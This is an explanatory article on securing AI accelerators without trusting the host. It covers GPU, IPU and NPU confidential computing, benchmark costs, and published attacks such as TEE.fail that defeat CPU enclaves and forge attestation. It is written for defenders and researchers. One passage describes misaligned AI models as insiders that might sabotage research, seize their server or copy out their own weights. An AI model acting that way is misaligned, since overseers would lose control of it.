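# Securing AI accelerators without trusting the host computer

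## What must be trusted when a model runs on an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Graphcore's intelligence processing units (IPUs) and Huawei's neural processing units (NPUs). In a data centre, the accelerator usually sits inside a server and connects to it over PCIe, the standard bus for add-on devices. The host is the rest of that server, including its main processor (CPU), memory, operating system and drivers, and often a hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several virtual ones.

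The host loads the model, allocates the accelerator's memory and issues its commands, so anyone who controls the host can normally read the model and the data passing through it. Confidential computing techniques protect data while a machine processes it. Most of those for accelerators still trust some part of the host, but a few trust none of it. One of these is IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), which Microsoft Research and Graphcore built into an experimental IPU board. Another is GuardAIn, first released as Ascend-CC, which Huawei researchers prototyped on the company's Ascend 910A NPU.

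### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to summarise a patient's notes. An AI company owns the model, and a cloud provider owns the server it runs on. The hospital's browser encrypts the notes before sending them, as it would for any website. In an ordinary service, the provider's software then decrypts the notes and holds them in the host's memory as plain text.

By then the host has already loaded the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from storage into the same memory. Stealing them at this stage only requires copying a file. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, lists several ways into host memory: a compromised operating system or hypervisor, another device plugged into the server, or a person extracting data from the memory chips. Each also lets an attacker change what is in memory,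 so the accelerator may receive altered weights or notes.

An AI framework such as PyTorch, together with the vendor's compiler, turns the model into operators, which are small compiled programs that each perform one step, for instance a matrix multiplication. An attacker who controls the host can swap one operator for another, and the accelerator will run whichever operator it receives.

The host then reserves regions of the accelerator's memory for the operators, the weights, the input, the output and some working space, and copies the material across the bus. It does this by direct memory access (DMA), in which hardware moves whole blocks between the two memories without the CPU handling each item. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), an early design for protecting GPUs, describes an attacker who reads or alters data in the transfer buffers, taps the PCIe bus, or reaches the accelerator's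 memory directly through the range of addresses that the device exposes to the CPU. *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues) points out that a malicious host could also declare the output region to be the memory that holds the model. The "answer" it later copied back would then contain weights.

The host then fills the accelerator's task queue. Each task on the Ascend NPU contains the starting address of an operator and the locations of its data and working space. Multiplying two matrices takes three tasks, which copy the matrices in, multiply them and copy the result out. The host's software calls loadModel to write the tasks into a reserved part of the NPU's memory, then sends executeModel, and a scheduler on the chip works through the tasks. On the NVIDIA GPUs that Volos and colleagues studied, the GPU instead fetches its commands from host memory.

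An attacker can add a task that copies part of the weights into the result, change a starting address so that a different program runs, or corrupt the computation by dropping or reordering tasks. These attacks use only valid commands, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the accelerator.

While the model runs, its weights and the patient's notes are stored unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. They have to be, because techniques for computing on encrypted data were not mature enough for AI inference at the required scale and speed, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The host can read that memory through its own mappings or the debugging functions that vendors supply for inspecting memory and timing execution. It can also write to the control registers and end a task early.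 On an accelerator that several customers share, it can start a second task to spy on the first.

Finally, the host copies the summary into its own memory and sends it to the hospital. Before sending it, the host can read the summary, rewrite it or substitute an old one.

All this assumes a genuine accelerator running genuine firmware, the low-level software inside the device. A host could install altered firmware before the request arrives, or pass the request to a program that imitates an accelerator.

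### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components whose failure could break the security guarantee. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" means that security depends on the component, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. For the hospital's request, the TCB of an ordinary server includes roughly the following:

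| Component | Its part in the request | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and its microcode (updatable code inside the processor) | Executes every instruction on the host | Any protection that the CPU enforces |
| Board firmware, including the management controller | Starts the server and lets staff administer it remotely | Control beneath the operating system, and a separate route to the accelerator's settings |
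| Hypervisor | Assigns memory and devices to virtual machines | The memory of every virtual machine, and the power to reassign the accelerator |
| Operating system | Manages host memory, files and programs | Notes, weights and summary in plain text |
| Accelerator driver | Allocates accelerator memory and submits commands | The memory layout and the task queue |
| AI framework, compiler and runtime | Turn the model into operators and tasks | The computation itself |
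| Accelerator firmware | Schedules tasks and controls access to the chip's memory | Everything the chip decrypts |
| Accelerator hardware | Computes on plain text and holds the keys | Everything, including the chip's identity |

Other devices with DMA access, such as network cards, belong on the list too wherever nothing restricts the memory they can reach.

Some of these entries are very large. Wang and colleagues counted 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's kernel driver and 5.0 million in AMD's GPU driver. ROCm, the AMD software that sits above the driver, has about 10 million. By comparison, the module Intel's processors use to supervise protected virtual machines has about 35,000. Line counts are a crude guide to risk, since much of a driver may never run on a given machine. But the components in the table do not protect against one another's failures, so one exploitable error in the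 driver exposes the notes even if the other seven entries have no flaws.

### The tools for shortening the list

Authenticated encryption, usually AES-GCM, prevents the host from reading the weights and the notes in transit or changing them undetected. The AI company encrypts the weights, and the hospital encrypts the notes, before either reaches the server. Each encrypted block carries a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed with a secret key. If the host changes a single bit, the tag no longer matches and the accelerator rejects the block. But a valid tag does not show that a block is new, so the host could still deliver yesterday's notes in place of today's. Protocols therefore also need to tie each block to its place in the sequence and its time.

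The accelerator must decrypt what it receives, and from then on the data's protection depends on who can reach the chip's memory. An SMMU or IOMMU (the name depends on the processor maker) is a hardware table that translates the addresses used on a bus into real memory locations and blocks any address without an entry. Servers commonly use one to keep devices out of the host's memory. In GuardAIn, the NPU instead uses its own SMMU to block the host, by deleting the entries through which the host could reach the model and the notes. It must do this before it decrypts anything, or the host could read the plain text in the interval.

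The hospital also needs to know that it is communicating with a real accelerator running the right firmware. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity and software with a key derived from a secret in its hardware, and the hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The hospital and the AI company agree on keys with the chip only after this check, so an impostor never gets a key that can decrypt their data. The messages pass through the host, but it cannot work out the keys from them.

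A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines these protections. It is a hardware-enforced area that other software on the machine cannot read or change, and it can prove to outsiders what it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that debugging features must be off inside it. TEEs began on CPUs. Intel's SGX protects a single application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing connects a virtual-machine TEE on the CPU to the GPU, so part of the host remains in the TCB. ITX and GuardAIn put the TEE around the accelerator and don't require one on the CPU.

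### The parties and the attackers

The hospital (the data owner), the AI company (the model owner) and the cloud provider (the machine operator) each have reason to distrust the other two. The data owner wants to keep the inputs and outputs from the others. The model owner wants the same for the weights, and the operator wants to be able to show its customers that it cannot see their data or weights. One party sometimes holds two roles, as when a cloud provider offers its own model. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights out of the direct reach of even the company that trained them.

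This makes the problem harder than keeping the cloud provider from snooping. The AI company supplies the operators, the code that runs on the accelerator, and could write one that copies the patient's notes into the output to collect later. GuardAIn encrypts every output with the data owner's key, so only the hospital that sent the notes can read the copy. A data owner might also conspire with the cloud provider to obtain the model's weights, so the protections on memory and commands must hold against both working together. Dhar and colleagues leave out of scope attacks in which a data owner tries to reconstruct a model from its answers to many ordinary queries.

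A rogue administrator has an easier job than an outside attacker because the administrator already controls the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's system, lists what such an administrator may do, including controlling the boot firmware and hypervisor, installing different firmware on the GPU, moving the GPU from one virtual machine to another, and removing it from the server. A remote intruder who exploits a software flaw can gain most of the same powers, except physical access to the hardware. Designs that distrust the host therefore need no separate defence for the two cases.

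State agencies can do more. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most sensitive AI systems, plan for operations equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, including physical intrusion. Most accelerator designs assume a weaker attacker. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), who describe ITX in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, assume that the attacker has physical access to the host and to the PCIe traffic but cannot extract secrets from inside the chip's package. Gu and colleagues likewise say that NVIDIA's protections do not cover an attacker who opens the package to probe its wiring. In this literature, "secure against physical access" usually means secure against someone who can reach the server and its buses but does not tamper with the chip itself.

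The last attacker is an AI system. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models, which may sabotage research or try to copy themselves out, as a distinct kind of insider. For example, a model working as a programming agent might gain control of the server it runs on. On an ordinary machine, it could then read its own weights from the accelerator's memory, as an administrator could. Blocking the host's access to that memory prevents this, but does not limit what the model writes in its legitimate output. The draft standard does not yet contain measures specific to this attacker, although, according to the draft, the defences against states should counter many of the same threats.

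### What excluding the host means

A design excludes the host from what must be trusted when the secrecy and correctness of the work do not depend on any part of it, including the CPU, board firmware, hypervisor, operating system, driver and any frameworks running there. The host still stores the encrypted weights, allocates memory, queues tasks and relays messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare it to a "router" that passes along data it cannot read. This works because, as Wang and colleagues observe, software can allocate memory for data without seeing its contents.

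Vaswani and colleagues consider training correct only if the finished model matches, bit for bit, the one that the same job would have produced with no attacker present. For inference, each request must return the same result as it would have without interference. The host can still corrupt a block or tamper with a command, but the accelerator must detect this and stop.

An excluded host can also always stop the work. It can discard the hospital's request, withhold the encrypted weights or cut the power, and no cryptography inside the accelerator can prevent this. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker in control of the host can deny service "at will", even with protection on both the CPU and the GPU. ITX and GuardAIn do not guarantee availability. AvaGPU, a design in the survey by Wang and colleagues, does address delays and interruptions to GPU tasks, but it relies on a trusted scheduler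 on the CPU side, which puts part of the host back into the TCB. A system that halts under attack is reasonable for an owner who mainly fears theft, but a hospital that needs its summaries on time must have another server available.

The host can still see when requests arrive and how much data moves. Under GuardAIn, it also sees the model's structure, because its software needs the layout of the layers to build the task list. The model owner can disguise the layers' names but not their arrangement. Vaswani and colleagues generally exclude traffic analysis, timing and power consumption from ITX's threat model.

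The TCB still includes the chip, its firmware, the manufacturer that certifies its keys, and the software that prepares the job before the host receives it. ITX relies on the AI framework and Graphcore's compiler to translate the model correctly, and the model owner runs them on a separate, trusted machine. If several parties distrust one another, each can compile the same source and check that the results match. Dhar and colleagues describe GuardAIn's TCB as the NPU alone. That is accurate for the server, but the hospital still depends on the browser that encrypts its notes and on Huawei's signature on the firmware.

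## How current confidential accelerators depend on the host processor

NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential computing mode, and the Blackwell generation that followed also has it. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the host, protected by a CPU TEE such as TDX or SEV-SNP. In the hospital's case, the notes and the weights both pass through that virtual machine as plain text on their way to the GPU, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection can read them there even if the GPU itself is secure.

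### From start-up to the first answer

NVIDIA publishes only overviews of the mode and keeps most of its firmware closed. Gu and colleagues worked out the sequence on an H100 with AMD processors. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log their activity, intercepted calls to the encryption library and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

The virtual machine starts first. The CPU creates a temporary key for it, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs, but can read that memory only in encrypted form. The CPU provides all of this protection. If the protection fails, the attacker can read or alter the serving software, the notes and the weights before the GPU receives anything.

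When the GPU boots, a small processor on it checks NVIDIA's signature on the main firmware before running it. The firmware comes with the driver, which puts it in ordinary host memory for the GPU to load. An attacker can change the firmware there, but the GPU will not run the altered version. Because the GPU does the check itself, this protection holds even if the attacker controls the virtual machine.

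The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and opening encrypted sessions. From that secret they derive 44 keys, with separate keys for different directions and types of traffic. One copy of the keys stays inside the GPU, and the other is in the virtual machine's memory, where only the CPU's TEE protects it. An attacker who reads that memory can decrypt traffic on the PCIe bus and send commands that the GPU accepts as the driver's.

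The GPU also has a firewall that blocks the rest of the host from most of the GPU's memory and most of its control registers, the settings through which software operates the chip. When Gu and colleagues read the whole register space of an H100 in this mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what they are for. The virtual machine, however, has full authority to configure the GPU and give it work, so an attacker who has taken over the virtual machine can order the GPU to copy the protected data out without breaking the firewall.

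Before the virtual machine sends any work to the GPU, a program inside the virtual machine requests a report signed by the GPU. The report contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The program compares them with NVIDIA's approved values and, if they match, allows the GPU to be marked as ready. The program relies on the CPU for protection. If that protection fails, an attacker could make the program approve either a GPU with altered firmware or software that imitates a GPU.

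The owners of the data and the model therefore need evidence from both chips. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a separate service that holds the key to the weights and releases it only to a virtual machine whose evidence matches the model owner's policy. An attacker who could forge the CPU's evidence, and had a real GPU to supply the rest, could obtain the key in an unprotected virtual machine. Wang and colleagues add that such combined checks require everyone involved to trust the CPU's manufacturer fully, and that the manufacturer's attestation service may learn the accelerator's identity and security settings.

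The hospital's notes can now move to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine cannot write directly into the GPU's protected region, so they exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that both can reach. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the notes with a session key and places them in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted notes, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into the protected region. A counter that advances with each message makes the GPU reject an old block if the host delivers it again. Results return by the same route. The serving software reads each new piece of the summary back into the virtual machine as the GPU produces it, so a failure of the CPU's TEE exposes the output as well as the input.

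Some information escapes even when both chips work as intended. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and the driver encrypt the contents of their control messages but leave the queue pointers readable. By changing the pointers, an attacker on the host might make the driver's calls run out of order, run twice or not run at all. How long a transfer takes can also reveal something about its size. The engine that wipes GPU memory can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so an attacker could tamper with the signal that a wipe has finished. The researchers could not determine how well NVIDIA protects the route that carries user data and operators, because the relevant parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, are closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

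The virtual machine also contains a lot of software, including an operating system, the AI framework and NVIDIA's kernel driver. By Wang and colleagues' count, only 9,612 of the driver's 1.4 million lines implement confidential computing. NVIDIA warns that the mode does not protect against vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, a malicious image supplied by the model provider, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) or physical attacks. Gu and colleagues describe a narrower exclusion for physical attacks, covering only sophisticated ones such as opening the chip's package.

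### What the protection costs

Four studies have run language models with NVIDIA's confidential computing mode on and off. They found that the mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens (pieces of words) generated per second, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to more than a third. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) used Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX.

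| Study | GPU | Model and set-up | Effect of turning protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 | Throughput 4–8% lower |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 on Google Cloud | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | Throughput 15% lower, wait for first token 21.8% longer |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 on Google Cloud | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | Throughput 17.5% lower, wait for first token 27.8% longer |
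| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B on SGLang, overlap off | Throughput 1.7–2.8% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B on SGLang as shipped, overlap on | Throughput 34–39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on patched SGLang | Under 1% at one standard length, at worst 6.5% at others |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Language models on vLLM | Throughput 13–27% lower |

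SGLang and vLLM are programs for serving language models. Wang, Waqas and Smith report throughput gaps of 17.7% for SGLang and 21.1% for vLLM, measured relative to the slower, confidential throughput. The percentages in the table are smaller because they show the drop relative to normal throughput.

The GPU's arithmetic accounts for almost none of the slowdown. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed with protection on. The GPU's memory is inside the chip's package and is protected by a firewall rather than encryption, so the GPU has nothing to decrypt while it calculates. Copying data from the host to the same GPU slowed from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. The CPU has to encrypt the data and send it through the bounce buffer, and copies within a single process queue for a small set of secure channels. Running several processes at once raised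 the rate to 34 gigabytes per second, so encryption speed is not the only limit.

Once the weights are on the GPU, little data needs to move, and small fixed delays matter more than bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one operator to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Generating one token can take nearly 200 submissions. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, protection lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a list of operators that the GPU replays on one command, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

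Confidential mode also prevents overlap, the common technique of copying one step's token back to the CPU while the GPU computes the next. The copy instead blocks the program until it finishes, leaving the GPU idle. This explains most of the loss with Qwen3-8B, where GPU utilisation under the heaviest load fell from 74% to 57%. Nemotron lost little because its design already rules out overlap. The patched SGLang gives the copy to a separate worker. Its result in the table comes from a much larger model, so the comparison with Qwen3-8B is imperfect. However, Asad and Grunseid also report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed.

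Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on vLLM by changing one setting, and up to 92% with a similar worker. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, and they lost access to the machine before they could repeat the 92% result. The two Blackwell studies also disagree about which operation contributes most to the delay on vLLM. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to operator submissions, while Yin and Wang trace nearly all of it to small memory copies. The studies used different GPUs and software, but both attribute the delay to how often the program crosses between CPU and GPU.

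Protected copies take a larger share of the time on faster GPUs, because copying has not sped up with computation. The copies ran at roughly 10 to 12 gigabytes per second on both the older H200 and two Blackwell GPUs. Yin and Wang saw losses of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, although the two machines ran different builds of vLLM. Loading a model slows down the most, since all the weights must be copied to the GPU. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load on the B300 with the default loader, and 8.4 seconds with one that spread the work over several secure channels. Losses of a few per cent are therefore realistic on one GPU, but only with serving software adapted to protected transfers.

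### Direct encrypted links

The bounce buffer exists because the GPU is not allowed to access the virtual machine's private memory. A group of industry standards would allow that access. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine, and PCIe IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic in the hardware at each end of the link. Intel's CPU support for these standards is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

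In the process Gu and colleagues describe, a trusted module on the CPU authenticates the device through SPDM, checks its firmware measurements against a policy and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the device. Once accepted, the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory by DMA. Each trusted packet on the bus carries a special mark, and the CPU's IOMMU lets only the assigned device reach that memory.

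This removes the software encryption and the extra copy. It should also prevent some leaks, because programmers no longer have to decide which data to encrypt before putting it in a shared buffer. Intel calls its support for NVIDIA GPUs through bounce buffers a "stepping stone" to TDX Connect.

The transition was still under way in the first half of 2026. Wang and colleagues list NVIDIA's B200 among the products that support TDISP, but Gu and colleagues found in the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 that Hopper and Blackwell still used only bounce buffers for encrypted transfers. Both Blackwell performance studies, which used newer 595-series drivers on the B200 and B300, also measured bounce buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026.

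Direct links require just as much trust in the CPU. IDE protects data only on the link, and the data is plain text again once it reaches the virtual machine. The CPU's module still vets the device, and the CPU's IOMMU still controls which memory the device can reach. An attacker who has broken TDX still gets the notes, the weights and control of the GPU. The virtual machine also has to trust the GPU more, since a compromised GPU could now read private memory that the bounce buffer kept out of its reach, so Intel's design counts the device as part of the virtual machine's TCB. The whole driver also stays inside the virtual machine.

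### The same choice in research

Most academic designs also rely on the CPU. Wang and colleagues found that 42 of the 51 designs in their survey use a CPU TEE. Graviton, from 2018, is an early example. It changed the GPU's command processor so that the GPU itself kept each customer's memory separate, and the driver did not have to be trusted. But the customer's own code ran in an Intel SGX enclave on the host, which encrypted the data and sent authenticated commands to the GPU. If SGX failed, an attacker could take the keys and the data before it was encrypted. Graviton could be tested only by emulation because outsiders could not modify NVIDIA's GPUs.

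Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, the first version of the GuardAIn paper, compared their design with 13 others. A selection shows how much of the host each one trusts:

| Design | Accelerator | Trusted parts of the host |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton | GPU | Intel SGX enclave, but not the driver |
| HIX | GPU | Intel SGX enclave and the driver |
| NVIDIA H100 | GPU | Confidential virtual machine, including the driver |
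| Honeycomb | GPU | AMD SEV, a security monitor and a program that checks GPU code before it runs, but not the driver |
| ACAI | GPU or FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) | Arm's confidential virtual machines, the driver and the PCIe port |
| ShEF | FPGA | None |
| ITX | IPU | None |
| Ascend-CC | NPU | None |

NVIDIA's product thus trusts more host software than Graviton did, because it moved the driver into the protected area.

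Nine designs in the survey work without a CPU TEE, but five of them are not complete alternatives because they have no attestation component and mainly concern encryption of the accelerator's memory. The other four are ShEF, ITX, GuardAIn and HETEE. HETEE places a security controller on the PCIe connection between the host and its accelerators. Dhar and colleagues classify it as trusting a driver and a monitor, and name only ShEF and ITX as earlier designs that removed all trust in the host. That leaves three or four of the 51 designs, depending on whether HETEE counts.

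### Why designers keep the CPU's TEE

A customer can move an existing application into a confidential virtual machine, along with PyTorch, CUDA and the driver, and Gu and colleagues confirm that the application itself needs no modification. Doing without the CPU's TEE has usually been harder. According to Dhar and colleagues, ITX requires extensive hardware changes and a specialised compiler, and it does not support interactive work, in which a programmer sends operators to the chip one at a time. Their own prototype runs standard AI frameworks on existing hardware, but they had to change the NPU's firmware, driver, runtime and operators. A chip's manufacturer can make such changes far more easily than a cloud provider or a university can, which helps to explain why so many researchers built on an existing TEE.

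Another attraction is that customers can share hardware. Cloud providers already divide servers into virtual machines, and a confidential virtual machine gives each customer a separate protected environment. NVIDIA can also split one GPU into partitions for several customers. Dhar and colleagues consider sharing an accelerator "irrelevant" for large language models, because Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B filled over 90% of their NPU's memory, and the larger model ran out of space on inputs above about 2,000 tokens. But that NPU has only 32 gigabytes of memory. A B200 has about 183 usable gigabytes, so a provider that serves small models could still have good reason to divide it.

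The CPU's TEE also gives the driver a trusted place to run. The driver decides where the weights go in the accelerator's memory and in what order the operators run. If it runs in a TEE, the accelerator can follow its decisions after verifying where they came from. If it runs on an untrusted host, the accelerator must check the decisions itself, for example by making sure that the output region does not overlap the model. It must also verify the order of commands as well as authenticate each one. Wang and colleagues criticise Graviton for protecting each command separately without verifying the sequence, which leaves a model's interdependent steps open to reordering.

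None of these reasons makes a CPU TEE unavoidable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the driver must run in one only in particular cases, such as when designers cannot change the hardware, firmware or software stack. NVIDIA controls all three for its own GPUs, so it depends on the CPU by choice, favouring compatibility over a smaller TCB.

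## Why complex processors keep failing and the case for trusting fewer parts

Researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU TEEs that most confidential accelerators depend on. Between September 2025 and November 2026, they disclosed at least ten attacks on Intel's or AMD's protections. Four need brief physical access to the server. The other six use only software and assume the attacker already controls the host, which is the kind of attacker TEEs are designed to stop.

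### Where the weaknesses come from

Many server CPUs run two programs on each core at once, which software sees as two logical cores. The programs share the core's circuits, and a change that one makes to those circuits can affect the other. AMD's Zen processors have a circuit called the stack engine, which helps track a program's position in its stack, the area of memory that holds temporary values and the addresses the program will return to. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an undocumented setting that turns this engine on or off. The processor does not synchronise the engine's state correctly between the two logical cores, so a malicious host can shift the stack position of a confidential virtual machine. The host never decrypts the virtual machine's memory but can make its programs use the wrong data or jump to the wrong place. CISPA, the German research centre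 where the team works, says the team demonstrated attacks on the login program OpenSSH, on sudo (which grants administrator rights) and on RSA keys. The flaw affects Zen 1 to Zen 5, and AMD has released microcode patches.

Optimisations for speed can leave traces that an attacker can measure. A CPU's cache keeps recently used data close to the core, and any given item could be in one of several slots. AMD's processors guess the slot from a short hash of the item's address and check the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the core sometimes works briefly with data from the wrong slot. The later check cancels the result, but by then the data may have affected the processor's state. *SKYFALL* (2026) shows that AMD's processors compute these hashes for physical and internal addresses as well as for the addresses that ordinary programs use. Privileged software on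 the host could exploit matching hashes to recover data from a confidential virtual machine. SKYFALL uses gaps in the fixes AMD had already issued for an earlier attack on this slot prediction.

Firmware is another layer that outsiders can seldom inspect. AMD's CPUs contain a secure processor, a small Arm core that sets up the memory protections and signs attestation reports. AMD published part of this core's firmware in 2023, and an outside researcher then found typographical errors and missing input checks in it, as Shen and Qin (2026) recount in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

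A more serious failure arose because this firmware depends on the rest of the chip. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that carries reads and writes between parts of an AMD processor. By changing the network's routing during start-up, a malicious host can make the secure processor complete its routine without putting the protections in place. The host can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the method succeeds every time and needs no physical access.

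Researchers found two more attacks of the same kind within months. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that changing the addresses of the chip's internal devices can make the secure processor write values that the attacker controls. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes how a host can redirect the secure processor's reads and writes from memory to a device. All three attacks alter routing that the secure processor relies on and the host can influence, which suggests that closing one route at a time does not solve the underlying problem.

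Some faults are in parts of the chip that nobody can update. AMD's secure processor starts by running code that is fixed in read-only memory during manufacture. On EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, this code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but does not check the firmware after decrypting it. An attacker who can alter the decryption key can therefore make the secure processor run code that AMD never approved. AMD briefly acknowledged the flaw in 2021 but could not replace the read-only code.

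AMD relied instead on a feature that gives each firmware version its own signing key. The chip derives these keys from a secret seed so that an old version cannot compute a newer version's key. An attacker could still run the old, flawed firmware, but a customer who insisted on a recent version would reject its reports. Shen and Qin defeated this defence too. The seed is stored in fuses, tiny switches that the chip can set only once. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses but not from writing to them, which allowed Shen and Qin to recover the seed and forge reports for any firmware version, including unreleased ones. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. Later generations of the chip also check the decrypted firmware.

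Finally, chip makers have weakened memory encryption to make it faster and to cover more memory. Early SGX, on Intel's desktop and laptop chips, encrypted a block differently each time it wrote it, and could detect whether someone had changed the block or replaced it with an old copy. This requires a counter for every block and more data to protect the counters, and this overhead grows with the amount of memory. According to *Poster: TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel gave up these protections to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte when it moved SGX to server chips. The TEE.fail attack exploits the lack of these protections.

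### TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025, and the full paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The attack was the first of its type on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

The attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. A logic analyser, which records electrical signals, then captures the encrypted data passing between the CPU and that module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the operating system. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the duration of the attack at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless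 TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts it at about 15 minutes.

The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the researchers exploited it without breaking the cipher, because the encryption is deterministic. Intel's server chips use AES-XTS, which encrypts each block of data using a secret key and the block's address in memory. The same value is encrypted differently at different addresses, but it looks identical on the bus each time it is written to the same address under the same key.

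Suppose the hospital's software records at one address whether a patient is pregnant, and the entry changes from no to yes and back to no. The attacker sees one string of apparently random bits, then another, then the first again. They cannot decrypt either string, but they know the entry has returned to its earlier value. If they learn elsewhere what the first string meant, they can read the entry whenever that string appears there. The method works best where a location can hold only a few possible values, since the attacker can then build a dictionary matching strings to values.

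Attackers can also learn cryptographic keys in this way, even though a key is a long random number that appears only once. Software that signs messages often processes the key in short pieces, and for each piece it looks up one of a small set of precomputed values. An attacker who can recognise the value learns that piece of the key. Programmers commonly write such software to take the same time whatever the key is. This prevents an attacker from learning the key by measuring timing, but repeated values are still visible on the memory bus.

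Intel's SGX and TDX both rely on a single small program, signed by Intel, that certifies the keys used in a machine's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted that program's key from a fifth-generation Xeon that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the highest status. With the key, they could sign a valid report for any SGX or TDX software, even if it was running with no protection at all. According to the Ritual essay, they produced a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest level. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned.

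On earlier AMD server processors, the hypervisor could read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and look for repeated values. Wilke had shown in a doctoral thesis that changes in deterministic ciphertext reveal information about the plain text. AMD's newest server processors, based on Zen 5, have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading this memory, but an interposer bypasses it by reading the bus directly. With the feature turned on, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. They do not report taking the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, gives SGX and TDX as examples of TEEs that keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. The AMD result therefore exposes the secrets of programs on the attacked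 server, while the Intel result also lets an attacker pass off other machines as protected.

### How the attack reached NVIDIA's GPUs

With NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, a customer checks reports from both the CPU and the GPU before sending any data. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They used the stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's report and supplied a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer. Both signatures were valid, and nothing in the reports showed that the GPU was not connected to the machine supposedly using it. Two applications, one a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

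A hospital that relied on the same checks would have sent its notes to an ordinary server, where the attacker could read them and change the summary.

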